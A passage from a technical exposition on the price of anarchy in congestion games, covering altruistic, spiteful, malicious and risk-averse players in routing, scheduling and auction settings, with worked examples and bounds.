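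| Delays | All selfish, any network | All at α = 1/2, any network | Half full altruists, parallel roads open to all (upper bound) | Half full altruists, series-parallel with closed routes: perversity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| Quadratic | 1.63 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 2 |
| Cubic | 1.90 | 1.11 | 1.31 | 2.5 |
| Degree 4 | 2.15 | 1.13 | 1.37 | 3 |

### Braess's paradox and the networks where altruists always help

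Road C does the damage only because some drivers can't use it. On parallel roads that are open to everybody, altruists never raise the total travel time. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, looked for the general conditions under which this holds, and found two for series-parallel networks whose delays are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients:

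- The network is symmetric, which means that selfish and altruistic drivers may use the same routes.
- The network is Braess-resistant, which means that drivers may use every route that the roads physically make possible.

If both hold, turning any altruists into selfish drivers never lowers the total travel time. This is because the change only moves traffic from routes that altruists use to routes that selfish drivers use. Altruists choose the routes where an extra driver adds least to the total, so the traffic moves to routes where it adds at least as much.

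The second condition concerns Braess's paradox, in which a new link lengthens travel times by letting drivers combine the two roads that get slower as traffic increases. A series-parallel network contains no such link, but banning certain combinations of roads can have the same effect.

In Hill and Brown's example, two thousand drivers travel through a middle town. On each of the two stages they choose between a narrow road, which takes x hours when x thousand drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes one hour. They may combine these roads in any way except taking the wide road on both stages, so the permitted combinations are exactly the routes of Braess's network after the new link has opened. A bypass around the town takes 3 hours.

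When everybody is selfish, a thousand drivers go narrow-wide and a thousand go wide-narrow. Each narrow road carries a thousand drivers, and every trip takes 2 hours. Suppose the thousand who go narrow-wide become full altruists. They count a narrow road with a thousand users as 2 hours, so their route counts as 3, the same as the bypass, and they may take the bypass. If they do, the narrow road on the first stage empties, and the selfish drivers switch to it and go narrow-narrow. Each narrow road again carries a thousand drivers, now the same thousand on both stages. The selfish drivers' trips still take 2 hours, but the altruists' take 3, so the total rises from 4,000 hours to 5,000.

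As with the three roads, a small change removes the ties. If the wide roads take 1.05 hours and the bypass 2.9, the altruists strictly prefer the bypass, and the total rises from 4,200 hours to 4,900.

Lifting the ban in the original network lets the altruists take both wide roads. That route takes 2 hours and delays nobody, so they perceive a cost of 2 instead of 3. The selfish drivers take both narrow roads, every trip takes 2 hours, and the total is back to 4,000.

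Open access isn't enough to prevent this harm outside the series-parallel class. Braess's network with a bypass added has the same routes as this example without any ban, and half-altruistic traffic does the same harm. A planner who wants to introduce altruistic vehicles therefore needs to consider both the shape of the network and who may use which road.

### The same question beyond traffic

Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study when altruists can do harm in games beyond routing. They consider a large population in which everybody chooses to cooperate or defect and receives the average payoff from meeting the others. Selfish players maximize their own payoff, while altruists choose whichever strategy raises average welfare at the margin. Altruists can lower welfare only if welfare is a convex function of the share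 of cooperators and there are enough altruists. If welfare is concave, they never do harm. Two parallel roads with linear delays that everybody may use are an example of the concave case, which fits the earlier results.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 22. Selfish players always defect, and if everybody is selfish, average welfare is 20. If a share u of the population cooperates, average welfare is

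18u² − 17u + 20.

This falls until 47% of the population cooperates and then rises, reaching 21 when everybody does. It doesn't get back above 20 until about 94% cooperate.

At the lowest point, welfare is about 16, which is 20% less than with only selfish players. Switching strategies there has no marginal effect on welfare, so altruists are indifferent, and the outcome is an equilibrium once they make up 47% of the population. This equilibrium is unstable, because if a few more altruists cooperate, cooperation raises welfare at the margin and the other altruists join in. Chen and colleagues cite a related result by Milchtaich that a group of equally altruistic players can do worse than a selfish group only at unstable equilibria.

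In a mixed population, though, the harm can be stable. Suppose 60% are altruists who all cooperate, while the selfish 40% defect. Welfare is then about 16.3. No altruist defects, because that would lower welfare further, and the selfish players gain by defecting whatever the others do. Welfare therefore stays well below the 20 it would be if everybody were selfish.

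## Allowing for spite and for regard that differs from person to person

Until now, each player has given everybody else the same weight. Real people care about their friends, ignore strangers and sometimes resent a rival. Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues, in *Inefficiency of Games with Social Context*, let the weight differ for every pair of players. Player i's perceived cost is

Pᵢ(s) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·Cⱼ(s),

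where αᵢⱼ is the weight that i puts on j's cost and αᵢᵢ is the weight on i's own. Regard need not be mutual, so αᵢⱼ and αⱼᵢ can differ. The usual name for such games is social context games, since the weights describe a social network. Social cost is still the sum of the direct costs.

The weights need some limit, because here too the price of anarchy has no upper bound if players may ignore their own costs. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues therefore assume that nobody cares more about another player than about themselves, and that no weight is negative. Dividing all of player i's weights by αᵢᵢ doesn't change the player's decisions, so we can set αᵢᵢ = 1 and assume the other weights are between 0 and 1.

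### Separating the selfish part from the altruistic part

At a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player lowers its perceived cost by committing to its optimal strategy oᵢ. The weighted cost changes from such a switch are therefore at least zero on average. Suppose that, at every profile s,

Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·[Cⱼ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Cⱼ(s)] ≤ λ·C(o) − (1−μ)·C(s).

Averaging over the equilibrium gives 0 ≤ λ·C(o) − (1−μ)·E[C(s)], and the familiar bound λ/(1−μ) follows.

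The terms with j = i involve only the players' own costs, so a smoothness result for selfish players, with constants λ₁ and μ₁, covers them. Bounding the sum of the other terms by λ₂·C(o) + μ₂·C(s) then gives a price of anarchy of at most (λ₁+λ₂)/(1−μ₁−μ₂).

For linear congestion games, λ₁ = 5/3 and μ₁ = 1/3. Let z and y again be the numbers of players on a resource with delay x in s and in o. A player who joins the resource slows each of its z users by one unit, and each unit counts at most once. Leaving a resource only helps others, which can't raise the leaving player's perceived cost. The altruistic part is therefore at most the sum of yz over the resources. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues take λ₂ = 2/3 and μ₂ = 1/3, which gives a price of anarchy of at most 7.

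Their inequality for the altruistic part alone, yz ≤ (2/3)y² + (1/3)z², fails at y = 2 and z = 3, where the left side is 6 and the right side 5⅔. The bound of 7 is still correct, because the two parts together satisfy y(z+1) + yz ≤ (7/3)y² + (2/3)z² for all whole numbers. Better constants exist, though:

2yz + y ≤ (17/5)y² + (2/5)z².

Five times the difference between the two sides is 2z² − 10yz + 17y² − 5y. This is 2z² for y = 0 and 2(z−2)(z−3) for y = 1, and for y ≥ 2 it has no real roots. The bound falls to (17/5)/(3/5) = 17/3, or about 5.67. Bilò proved that 17/3 is exact for pure equilibria and left open whether coarse correlated equilibria could be worse, which this calculation rules out.

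### Friends in the way

A game with two groups of three players reaches a price of anarchy of 17/3. Each player cares about the other group's members as much as about themselves and ignores the rest of their own group. Player i owns a resource hᵢ with delay x/2 and a resource gᵢ with delay x, and can use this pair at a cost of 1.5. Alternatively, the player can use all three of the other group's h resources and two of its g resources, which are assigned so that every g has two users if everyone chooses this alternative.

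If all six players use their bundles, every h has three players and a delay of 1.5, and every g has two players and a delay of 2. Each player's cost is then 3·1.5 + 2·2 = 8.5.

A player who moved back to its own pair would share it with members of the other group, whom it cares about. Its own cost would fall to 2 + 3 = 5, but it would slow three of them by half a unit each on its h and two of them by one unit each on its g. Its perceived cost would be 5 + 3.5 = 8.5, so it has no reason to move. The move would also speed up the players it left behind, but it ignores them because they belong to its own group.

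Pairwise regard gives a worse price of anarchy than uniform altruism because friendships can make a player count all of the harm it does and none of the relief it gives. A player with the same regard for everybody counts both, and the price of anarchy then never exceeds 3.

Differences in regard can also make the best equilibrium worse, whereas uniform altruism always improves it. When regard is mutual, Bilò shows that the price of stability is at most 2 and gives games in which it comes arbitrarily close to 1.71, compared with 1.58 for selfish players.

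Bilò shows that a pure equilibrium always exists if αᵢⱼ = αⱼᵢ for every pair and nobody cares more about others than about themselves. When regard is one-sided, there may be no pure equilibrium. Suppose three drivers choose between two roads, and each road's delay equals the number of drivers on it. Besides themselves, Ann cares only about Bob, Bob only about Cem and Cem only about Ann, and each gives the other's delay the same weight as their own. If Ann shares a road with Bob, she perceives a cost of 2 + 2 = 4. Moving to Cem's road leaves her own delay at 2 but cuts Bob's to 1, so she moves. Cem now shares with Ann and moves to Bob's road for the same reason. Bob then moves to Ann's road, and the cycle repeats.

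If each player uses one resource and all resources have the same linear delay, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues reduce the bound to about 4.24. The smaller bound requires identical delays, because Bilò's proof that 17/3 is exact uses games in which each player uses one resource but the delays differ.

### Scheduling and advertising auctions

In the scheduling games that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues study, each machine runs its shortest jobs first and social cost is the sum of completion times. The selfish constants are λ₁ = 2 and μ₁ = 0 when machines differ only in speed, and λ₁ = 2 and μ₁ = 1/2 when processing times can vary freely between machines. A job that switches machines delays only the longer jobs there, and the altruistic part is at most x·C(o) + C(s)/x for any x > 0. Choosing the best x in each case bounds the price of anarchy by about 7.46 in the first and 23.3 in the second.

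These numbers are much higher than necessary. When pairwise weights are between 0 and 1, player i's term in the smoothness condition is at most its own new cost plus all the delay its arrival causes. That sum is the player's cost in the social contribution game described earlier, which Rahn and Schäfer proved smooth with λ = 2 and μ = 1/2. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 4 in both kinds of scheduling game for any such weights.

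The guarantee weakens more in auctions. In a generalized second-price auction, used to sell advertising, n bidders compete for slots with different click rates. The highest bidder gets the best slot, the next bidder gets the next slot, and so on, and each pays the next-highest bid for every click. For selfish bidders, the constants λ = 1/2 and μ = 1 give a price of anarchy of at most 4. With pairwise regard, the bound rises to 2(n+1).

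The proof allows that any one bidder's change of bid could wipe out the payoffs of all the others. Summed over n bidders, these losses can reach n−1 times the total welfare. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues report that this analysis is essentially tight, so the guarantee does weaken as the number of bidders grows. They left spite for future research.

### A model that includes mild spite

Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, model altruism and spite on one scale. A player on a resource with x users perceives the load as 1 + ρ(x−1), so ρ measures how much players weigh the presence of others. The planner calculates social cost with a load of 1 + σ(x−1). The standard game with selfish players has ρ = σ = 1. Setting σ = 1/2 suits queues in random order, where a player waits for half of the others on average.

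For linear costs the price of anarchy is

(2ρ(1+σ)+1)/(ρ+1)

whenever ρ lies between σ and 2σ and σ is at least 1/2. In the queues, players who judge their average wait correctly have ρ = σ = 1/2, and the value is 5/3. For ρ above 2σ, the price of anarchy is ρ + 1.

An altruist with level α perceives a cost of 1 + (1+α)m on a resource with delay x and m other users, as shown earlier. Altruism in linear games is therefore the case σ = 1, ρ = 1+α, and the formula becomes

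(4ρ+1)/(ρ+1) = (5+4α)/(2+α),

the bound for uniform altruism. Kleer and Schäfer show that it remains asymptotically tight even when all players travel between the same two points of a network, so giving everybody the same options isn't enough to make altruism helpful.

Values of ρ below 1 correspond to negative α, and the price of anarchy given by the formula keeps falling as ρ decreases. At α = −1/4, where a player would accept a minute's delay to delay the others by more than four minutes in total, it is 2.29 instead of 2.5. Kleer and Schäfer prove that the formula holds down to ρ ≈ 0.626 (printed as 0.625), or α ≈ −0.374. The price of anarchy there is 1 + 2/√3 ≈ 2.155, the lowest for any ρ.

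### Why a little spite can help

In the circular game that proves the bound of 5/2 for selfish players, a player who switches from its triple to its own pair still has a cost of 5 but increases the others' total delay. A spiteful player counts that increase as a benefit, so it switches.

With α = −1/4, staying has a perceived cost of 1 + 1.75 + 1.75 = 4.5, while switching to the pair has a perceived cost of 2.5 + 1.75 = 4.25, so the bad outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Any amount of spite removes it. Spite lowers the perceived cost of sharing a resource but doesn't change that of using an empty one, so players stop taking long detours to avoid each other.

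The worst case improves only gradually because other games replace this one as the worst case. If the resources that carry two players each in the bad outcome have delay (1+α)x instead of x, players are again indifferent between the triple and the pair, and the ratio between the two outcomes is (5+4α)/(2+α).

Below ρ ≈ 0.626, crowding becomes the larger problem. Suppose 11 drivers can share a road that takes x hours with x drivers, or each use a private road that takes 3 hours. If α = −0.8, then ρ = 0.2, and a driver on the shared road with ten others perceives a cost of 1 + 0.2·10 = 3. Nobody leaves, and the drivers spend 11 hours each, 121 in total. The best arrangement takes 31. Larger games of this kind push the ratio towards

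4/(ρ(4−ρ)),

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 0. At ρ = 0, a driver who leaves a road with n users saves n−1 hours and saves the others n−1 hours between them. A driver who resents others' gains as much as they value their own is indifferent.

The hardest cases in the proof also change at the threshold, ρ ≈ 0.626. Above it, they are resources with one or two users where the optimum has one. At the threshold, the condition first fails for heavily used resources that carry about 3.7 times their optimal number of players.

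Kleer and Schäfer left open the exact price of anarchy below the threshold, though it was already known to be at least 2.155. *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (2020) gives the missing upper bound.

| α | ρ | Price of anarchy, linear congestion games | Price of stability, linear congestion games | Price of anarchy, one resource each from a common list (pure equilibria) |
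|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.33 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 2.29 | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| −0.374 | 0.626 | 2.155 | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | At least 2.29 | At least 2.29 | 2.29 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | At least 5.26 | At least 5.26 | 5.26 |

The price of stability rises as soon as players become spiteful, so mild spite helps only where nobody can steer them to a good equilibrium. In games where each player picks one resource from a common list, spite raises even the price of anarchy. Players there can't take detours through several resources, and selfish players already crowd the best ones.

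A planner can get the same benefit from selfish players by charging them a fee. Dividing a player's perceived cost by ρ shows that players with ρ < 1 behave like selfish players who pay a fixed fee of (1−ρ)/ρ times a resource's slope each time they use it. At ρ ≈ 0.626 the fee is about 0.6 times the slope. Like spite, the fee discourages players from using many resources. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos had already proposed this fee and proved the bound of 2.155 for it, assuming that the planner refunds the money.

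### Spite in heavy traffic

Spite has no such advantage when every driver is negligible. In *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, Chen and Kempe proved that the bound 4/(3+2α−α²) for linear delays also applies to negative α. With ρ = 1+α, the bound becomes 4/(ρ(4−ρ)), so the last column of the table also gives these values. Schäfer's 2013 slides, *Altruism and Spite in Games*, print −α² as +α². This must be a slip, because full altruists would then do better than the optimum.

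In Pigou's two-road example with α = −1/2, the narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it, and the wide road now takes half an hour. If everybody takes the narrow road, each trip takes an hour, but drivers count it as only 1 − ½ = ½ hour because they enjoy the delay they cause. That is no worse than the wide road, so they all stay. Sending three quarters of them down the wide road would cut the average trip to 26 minutes and 15 seconds, so the ratio is 2.29. Selfish drivers already overuse roads that slow down with traffic, and spite increases that overuse.

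### Players who only want to disrupt

A spiteful player still cares about its own cost, unlike the malicious traffic that Moshe Babaioff, Robert Kleinberg and Christos Papadimitriou studied, which is routed only to delay everyone else. They found that such traffic sometimes helps the other players, an effect they called the windfall of malice.

In Braess's network, malicious traffic can shorten every commuter's trip. With the new link open and no malicious traffic, every trip takes 2 hours. Suppose the link takes no time until its traffic equals the whole commuter traffic, and that delays rise very steeply beyond that. Malicious traffic half as large as the commuter traffic then enters at one end of the link and leaves at the other. Only about half the commuters can still use the link without long delays, and the rest return to the two original routes. Each of the two roads with delay x then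 carries three quarters of the commuters, and every commuter's trip takes an hour and 45 minutes.

For guarantees, it is safer to assume nothing about what the disruptive players want. Computer scientists call players who may do anything Byzantine, and Aaron Roth analysed linear congestion games with such players. A simple bound follows from the smoothness argument. Let k Byzantine players join a game with delays x, let w ≤ k be their number on a resource, and let o be the best outcome for the selfish players on their own. Since no selfish player gains by switching to its strategy in o,

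Σₑ z(z+w) ≤ Σₑ y(z+w+1).

The left side is the selfish players' total cost. The new terms yw on the right add up to at most k·C(o). As before, y(z+1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², so the total cost is at most (5/2 + 3k/2)·C(o).

Each Byzantine player therefore adds at most one and a half times the optimal cost. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. If each selfish player has its own road and every Byzantine player can occupy all of these roads, k Byzantine players multiply the cost by 1+k.

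Avrim Blum and colleagues showed that valid utility games keep their factor of 2 guarantee even when some players are Byzantine. The result depends on the rule that an extra pick never lowers welfare, so a Byzantine player cannot reduce the welfare that the others' picks produce.

### Bidding to hurt a rival

Felix Brandt, Tuomas Sandholm and Yoav Shoham studied how spite affects sealed-bid auctions. In a second-price auction, a selfish bidder does best to bid their true value. But the highest losing bid sets the winner's price, so a spiteful bidder has a reason to bid above their true value.

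Suppose a bidder who values the item at v faces one selfish rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and gives the rival's payoff a weight of −k. Raising the bid b slightly matters in two cases. If the rival's value is just about b, the bidder now wins and pays b for something worth v, which loses b − v. If the rival's value is higher, which has probability 1−b, the rival still wins but pays a little more, and the bidder counts k times that amount as a gain. The best bid balances the two effects, b − v = k(1−b), so

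b = (v+k)/(1+k).

With k = 1/2, a bidder who values the item at 0.4 bids 0.6. If the rival values it at 0.5, the spiteful bidder wins and pays 0.5, even though the rival values the item more. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues assume in their auction bounds that nobody bids above their value, so the bounds don't cover such bidders.

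## Allowing for risk aversion in routing and in auctions

So far, every road has had a known delay for each level of traffic. Real delays also depend on the weather, accidents and traffic lights, and some drivers choose a road that is slower on average but more reliable. Even if these drivers are neither altruistic nor spiteful, their perceived cost differs from their expected travel time.

### Four ways to model a dislike of uncertain trips

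Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2018), in *Risk-Averse Selfish Routing*, mainly use the mean-variance model, in which the perceived cost of a route is

expected delay + γ · variance of the delay.

The coefficient γ measures how strongly drivers dislike risk. Variance is in hours squared, so γ is in units of one per hour. Suppose a trip takes one hour on average with a standard deviation of half an hour, so its variance is 0.25. A driver with γ = 2 perceives it as 1 + 2·0.25 = 1.5 hours.

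If delays on different roads are independent, their variances add up along a route. Each road then has a perceived cost dₑ + γ·vₑ, where dₑ is its expected delay and vₑ its variance. The game is an ordinary nonatomic congestion game with these costs in place of delays, so an equilibrium exists under the usual conditions. Any stretch of a best route is a best route between its own endpoints, which the proofs below rely on.

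In this model, drivers may reject a route that is never slower than the one they choose, which is a known flaw. Suppose one route always takes an hour, and another takes either 30 or 60 minutes with equal probability. With γ = 5, drivers perceive the second as taking 0.75 + 5·0.0625 = 1.06 hours and choose the first.

Using the standard deviation instead of the variance keeps everything in units of time. If delays follow a normal distribution, a trip takes no longer than the expected delay plus 1.645 standard deviations on 95% of days, so the added term is much like the buffer people allow before a flight. But the standard deviations of independent delays don't add up along a route. Suppose γ = 1, and the first half of a trip offers a reliable road that takes 12 minutes and an unreliable one that takes 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Drivers who go only that far prefer the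 reliable road, at 12 against 13. If the second half takes 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the whole trip counts as 36 minutes with the reliable road and 30 + √(3² + 4²) = 35 with the unreliable one, so drivers who continue prefer the unreliable road.

An equilibrium still exists in this model if the standard deviations change continuously with traffic, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a driver's best route. The amount of traffic on each road is also not enough to tell whether drivers are in equilibrium, because that depends on which roads each driver combines into a route.

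A driver can also minimize a quantile of the travel time directly, such as the time within which the trip finishes on 95% of days. Quantiles don't add up along a route either. If each of two roads has an independent 4% chance of a long jam, the 95% quantile for each road excludes the jam, but the chance of at least one jam is 7.8%, so the 95% quantile for the whole route includes it. For normally distributed delays, quantiles reduce to the model with standard deviations.

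Reshef Meir and David Parkes, in *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* (2014), model the most cautious drivers, who know the traffic on each road only up to a factor r and plan for the worst case. They perceive a linear delay ax + b as arx + b, so the game is still an ordinary congestion game and has an equilibrium. An altruist with α = r − 1 perceives the same cost, so the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 at r = 1 to 1 at r = 2, as it does for equally altruistic traffic.

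Above r = 2, drivers avoid congestion too much, and the worst case rises again as r²/(4(r−1)), returning to 4/3 at r = 4. Suppose a narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it, and a wide road always takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. Drivers with r = 4 perceive the narrow road as taking 4x hours, so only two thirds of them use it. The average trip takes 80 minutes, but it would take an hour if everybody used the narrow road. *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks* (2017) also gives guarantees for traffic in which some drivers are more cautious than others.

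| What drivers minimize | Adds up along a route? | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Expected delay + γ · variance | Yes, if delays are independent | Exists, as in an ordinary congestion game |
| Expected delay + γ · standard deviation | No | Exists if standard deviations are continuous |
| A quantile of the delay | No | Exists for normal delays, as with standard deviations |
| Delay at the worst possible traffic | Yes | Exists, as in an ordinary congestion game |

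### The same game under different attitudes to risk

In *Risk sensitivity of price of anarchy under uncertainty* (2013), Georgios Piliouras, Evdokia Nikolova and Jeff Shamma proved tight bounds on the price of anarchy for atomic congestion games with uncertain costs under a wide range of risk attitudes. The price of anarchy falls in some of their models and becomes unbounded in others, according to the summary by Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses in *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing* (2015).

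The circular game from the selfish case illustrates how much players' attitude to risk matters. Suppose each resource serves its users one at a time in random order, taking an hour for each. With x users, a player waits (x+1)/2 hours on average and x hours at worst, including its own turn. If all three players use their triples, each waits 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4 hours on average. A player who switched back to its own pair would share one resource with two other players and the other resource with one, and would wait 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 hours on average, so risk-neutral players would switch.

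Players who assume they will be last in every queue expect to wait 5 hours on the triple and 3 + 2 = 5 hours on the pair, so they stay on the triple. They wait 4 hours on average, but would each wait 2 hours if they all used their pairs. The ratio of 2 is the worst possible for such players, by Kleer and Schäfer's formula with ρ = 1 and σ = 1/2. The worst ratio for risk-neutral players is 5/3.

Optimistic players, who expect to be first in every queue, can do much worse because they expect crowding not to delay them. Like very spiteful drivers, they may all stay on one shared resource even though each has a private one that is only slightly slower. The average wait then grows without limit as the number of players increases.

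### Separating risk aversion from selfishness

A price of anarchy for risk-averse drivers combines the loss from selfish choice with the loss from avoiding risk. *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing* (Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2014) measures the second loss alone. It defines the price of risk aversion as the worst-case ratio C(x)/C(z), where x is the equilibrium of risk-averse drivers and z is the equilibrium on the same network if those drivers were risk-neutral.

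The social cost C is the total expected delay in both cases. Nikolova and Stier-Moses argue that a planner looks at many days, over which random variations in delay average out, and that emissions depend on total travel time. Including the drivers' risk aversion in C would also make its definition depend on γ.

In the following example, risk-averse drivers overuse the safe road. The safe road takes 1.5x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it. The risky road takes an hour on average, whatever its traffic, with a variance of 0.25. All drivers have γ = 2.

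- Risk-neutral drivers use the safe road until 1.5x = 1. Two thirds of them take it, and every trip takes an hour on average.
- Risk-averse drivers count the risky road as 1.5 hours. They all take the safe road, and every trip takes 90 minutes.
- A planner would put a third of the drivers on the safe road, for an average of 50 minutes.

Selfishness alone raises the average from 50 to 60 minutes, a factor of 1.2, and risk aversion raises it from 60 to 90, a factor of 1.5.

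Risk aversion can also shorten the average trip. In Pigou's original example, where the narrow road takes x hours and the wide one always takes an hour, suppose that only the narrow road is unreliable, with a variance of 0.25x. Drivers with γ = 2 perceive it as taking 1.5x hours, just as drivers of altruism level 1/2 did, so the average trip again takes 46 minutes and 40 seconds instead of an hour. The variance acts like a toll on the road that selfish drivers overuse. If the variance were the same multiple of the expected delay on every road, risk aversion would not change drivers' routes, because all perceived costs would grow by the same factor.

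### A bound that depends on the network

Let κ be the largest ratio of variance to expected delay on any road when risk-averse drivers are in equilibrium. In the example with the safe and the risky road, κ = 0.25, so γκ = 0.5 and the price of risk aversion is at least 1 + γκ = 1.5. Making the risky road more variable and the safe road correspondingly slower when full raises the price of risk aversion without limit, so bounding it requires some limit on κ.

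For drivers with the same γ who all travel between the same two points, Nikolova and Stier-Moses prove that

price of risk aversion ≤ 1 + ηγκ,

whatever the delay and variance functions. The number η depends on the network. It is at most half the number of junctions, or more precisely (n−1)/2 rounded up for n junctions, counting the origin and destination.

The proof divides the roads into two sets. Set A contains the roads that carry at least as much traffic under z as under x, and set B contains the roads that are busier under x. Roads that neither equilibrium uses don't matter.

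If some route consists only of roads in A, the bound is 1 + γκ. Let the total traffic be 1, so that C is the average delay, and let p be such a route. In the risk-averse equilibrium, no used route has a higher perceived cost than p, and a route's perceived cost is at least its expected delay. Therefore

C(x) ≤ (1+γκ)·d_p(x) ≤ (1+γκ)·d_p(z) = (1+γκ)·C(z).

The second inequality holds because every road on p is at least as busy under z. The last step holds because z uses every road on p, and all routes made of used roads have the same expected delay in a risk-neutral equilibrium.

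There may be no such route, but there is always an alternating path, which runs forward along roads in A and backward along roads in B. We can find one by starting from the origin and repeatedly adding junctions that can be reached in this way. If the search got stuck before the destination, every road leaving the group of junctions found so far would be busier under x than under z, and no road entering it would be. The net traffic out of the group would then be greater under x than under z, which is impossible because the total traffic is the same.

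Suppose the path consists of a forward piece A₁, a backward piece B₁ and another forward piece A₂. Risk-averse drivers use B₁, so some of them take a route that leads from the origin to B₁ along roads C₁, then along B₁, and then to the destination along roads D₁. Since nobody gains by taking a different way, the perceived costs satisfy

C₁ + B₁ ≤ A₁ and B₁ + D₁ ≤ A₂.

Adding these and subtracting B₁ shows that the drivers' whole route has a perceived cost of at most A₁ + A₂ − B₁. Perceived costs are at most 1+γκ times the expected delays on the A pieces and at least the expected delay on B₁, so

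C(x) ≤ (1+γκ)·(delay on A₁ and A₂) − (delay on B₁).

Replacing the traffic x by z on the right can only raise it, because A roads get busier and B roads less busy. The risk-neutral equilibrium satisfies a matching inequality in the other direction:

C(z) ≥ (delay on A₁ and A₂) − (delay on B₁).

Combining the two gives C(x) ≤ C(z) + γκ·(delay on A₁ and A₂ under z). Each forward piece is part of a route that risk-neutral drivers use, so its delay is at most C(z), and therefore C(x) ≤ (1 + 2γκ)·C(z). With η forward pieces, the same argument gives a factor of 1 + ηγκ.

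### Networks that reach the bound

Series-parallel networks always have an alternating path without backward pieces, so the price of risk aversion is exactly 1 + γκ, however large the network is.

In Braess's network, which has four junctions, the ratio can reach 1 + 2γκ. Suppose again that γκ = 0.5. Each of the two original routes combines a reliable road with an unreliable one. A reliable road takes no time until half the traffic uses it, then its travel time rises steadily to half an hour when all the traffic does. An unreliable road takes an hour on average regardless of traffic, but risk-averse drivers count it as 1.5 hours. The link between the midpoints of the two routes is reliable and takes an hour.

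Risk-neutral drivers split evenly between the two original routes, and every trip takes an hour on average. Risk-averse drivers all use the link to avoid the unreliable roads. Both reliable roads fill up, and each trip takes 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 hours. No driver gains by switching back, because they would count either original route as 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 hours.

Lianeas and colleagues build larger examples by replacing each of the two unreliable roads with a copy of the whole network and adjusting the delays of the reliable roads. Risk-neutral trips still take an hour, but with γκ = 0.5, risk-averse trips take 3 hours with eight junctions and 5 hours with sixteen. With n junctions, the ratio of risk-averse to risk-neutral travel time is 1 + γκ·n/2, which matches the upper bound whenever n is a power of 2.

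These examples need delays that stay at zero and then rise sharply. Nikolova and Stier-Moses also give a version of Braess's network with linear delays, for which the ratio is (1+3γκ)/(1+γκ), or 1.67 instead of 2 when γκ = 0.5.

### Bounds for each class of delays

A different bound holds for networks of any size but depends on how steep the delays are. Suppose that every delay function satisfies

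y·d(x) ≤ y·d(y) + μ·x·d(x)

for all traffic levels x and y, with μ < 1. Linear delays satisfy this with μ = 1/4, as in the first section. The price of risk aversion is then at most

(1+γκ)/(1−μ).

Meir and Parkes first proved this as a consequence of a more general result in *Playing the Wrong Game* (2014). Lianeas and colleagues have a shorter proof. In the risk-averse equilibrium, no driver gains by switching to a route that z uses, so

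Σₑ xₑ·[dₑ(xₑ) + γvₑ(xₑ)] ≤ Σₑ zₑ·[dₑ(xₑ) + γvₑ(xₑ)].

On roads in B, which have xₑ > zₑ, the variance terms on the left are at least as large as those on the right, so we can drop both. On roads in A, we drop the variance terms on the left and replace those on the right by at most γκ·zₑ·dₑ(xₑ), which is at most γκ·zₑ·dₑ(zₑ) because these roads are busier under z. Applying the condition on delays to the roads in B gives

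C(x) ≤ (1+γκ)·C(z) + μ·C(x),

and solving for C(x) finishes the proof.

The proof doesn't use the fact that z is an equilibrium, so z can be any division of the traffic, including the optimal one. The bound therefore also limits the price of anarchy of risk-averse drivers. It extends to drivers whose learning has no regret in perceived cost, provided κ bounds the variability in every round, because the inequalities hold separately for each round's traffic.

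This bound overestimates the price of risk aversion when γκ is small. With no risk, it gives 4/3 for linear delays, but the two equilibria are then the same, so the ratio is 1. Lianeas and colleagues construct networks with a ratio of 1 + γκ/(1−μ) for μ = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which is close to the upper bound when γκ is large. These cases do not include linear delays, for which μ = 1/4. At γκ = 0.5, the worst ratio for linear delays is between 1.67 and 2.

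The table shows both kinds of upper bound. When both apply, the lower one counts.

| Upper bound on the price of risk aversion | γκ = 0.1 | γκ = 0.5 | γκ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series-parallel networks, any delays | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 junctions, any delays | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 junctions, any delays | 1.4 | 3 | 5 |
| 16 junctions, any delays | 1.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Any network, linear delays | 1.47 | 2 | 2.67 |
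| Any network, quadratic delays | 1.79 | 2.44 | 3.25 |
| Any network, cubic delays | 2.09 | 2.84 | 3.79 |
| Any network, degree 4 | 2.37 | 3.23 | 4.30 |

### Where the routing proofs stop

The alternating-path proof compares perceived costs piece by piece, which works because variances add. With standard deviations, the saving from one piece depends on the rest of the route. The lower bounds still hold, with κ redefined as the largest ratio of standard deviation to expected delay, because each route in the examples has at most one unreliable road. Lianeas and colleagues prove matching upper bounds of 1 + γκ for alternating paths with one forward piece, and 1 + 2γκ for paths with two forward pieces and at most one backward road. Their 2015 paper stated the second bound for a wider family of networks. The 2018 version adds the condition on backward roads and thanks a referee for finding a problem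 in one of the proofs. The upper bound for general networks remains open.

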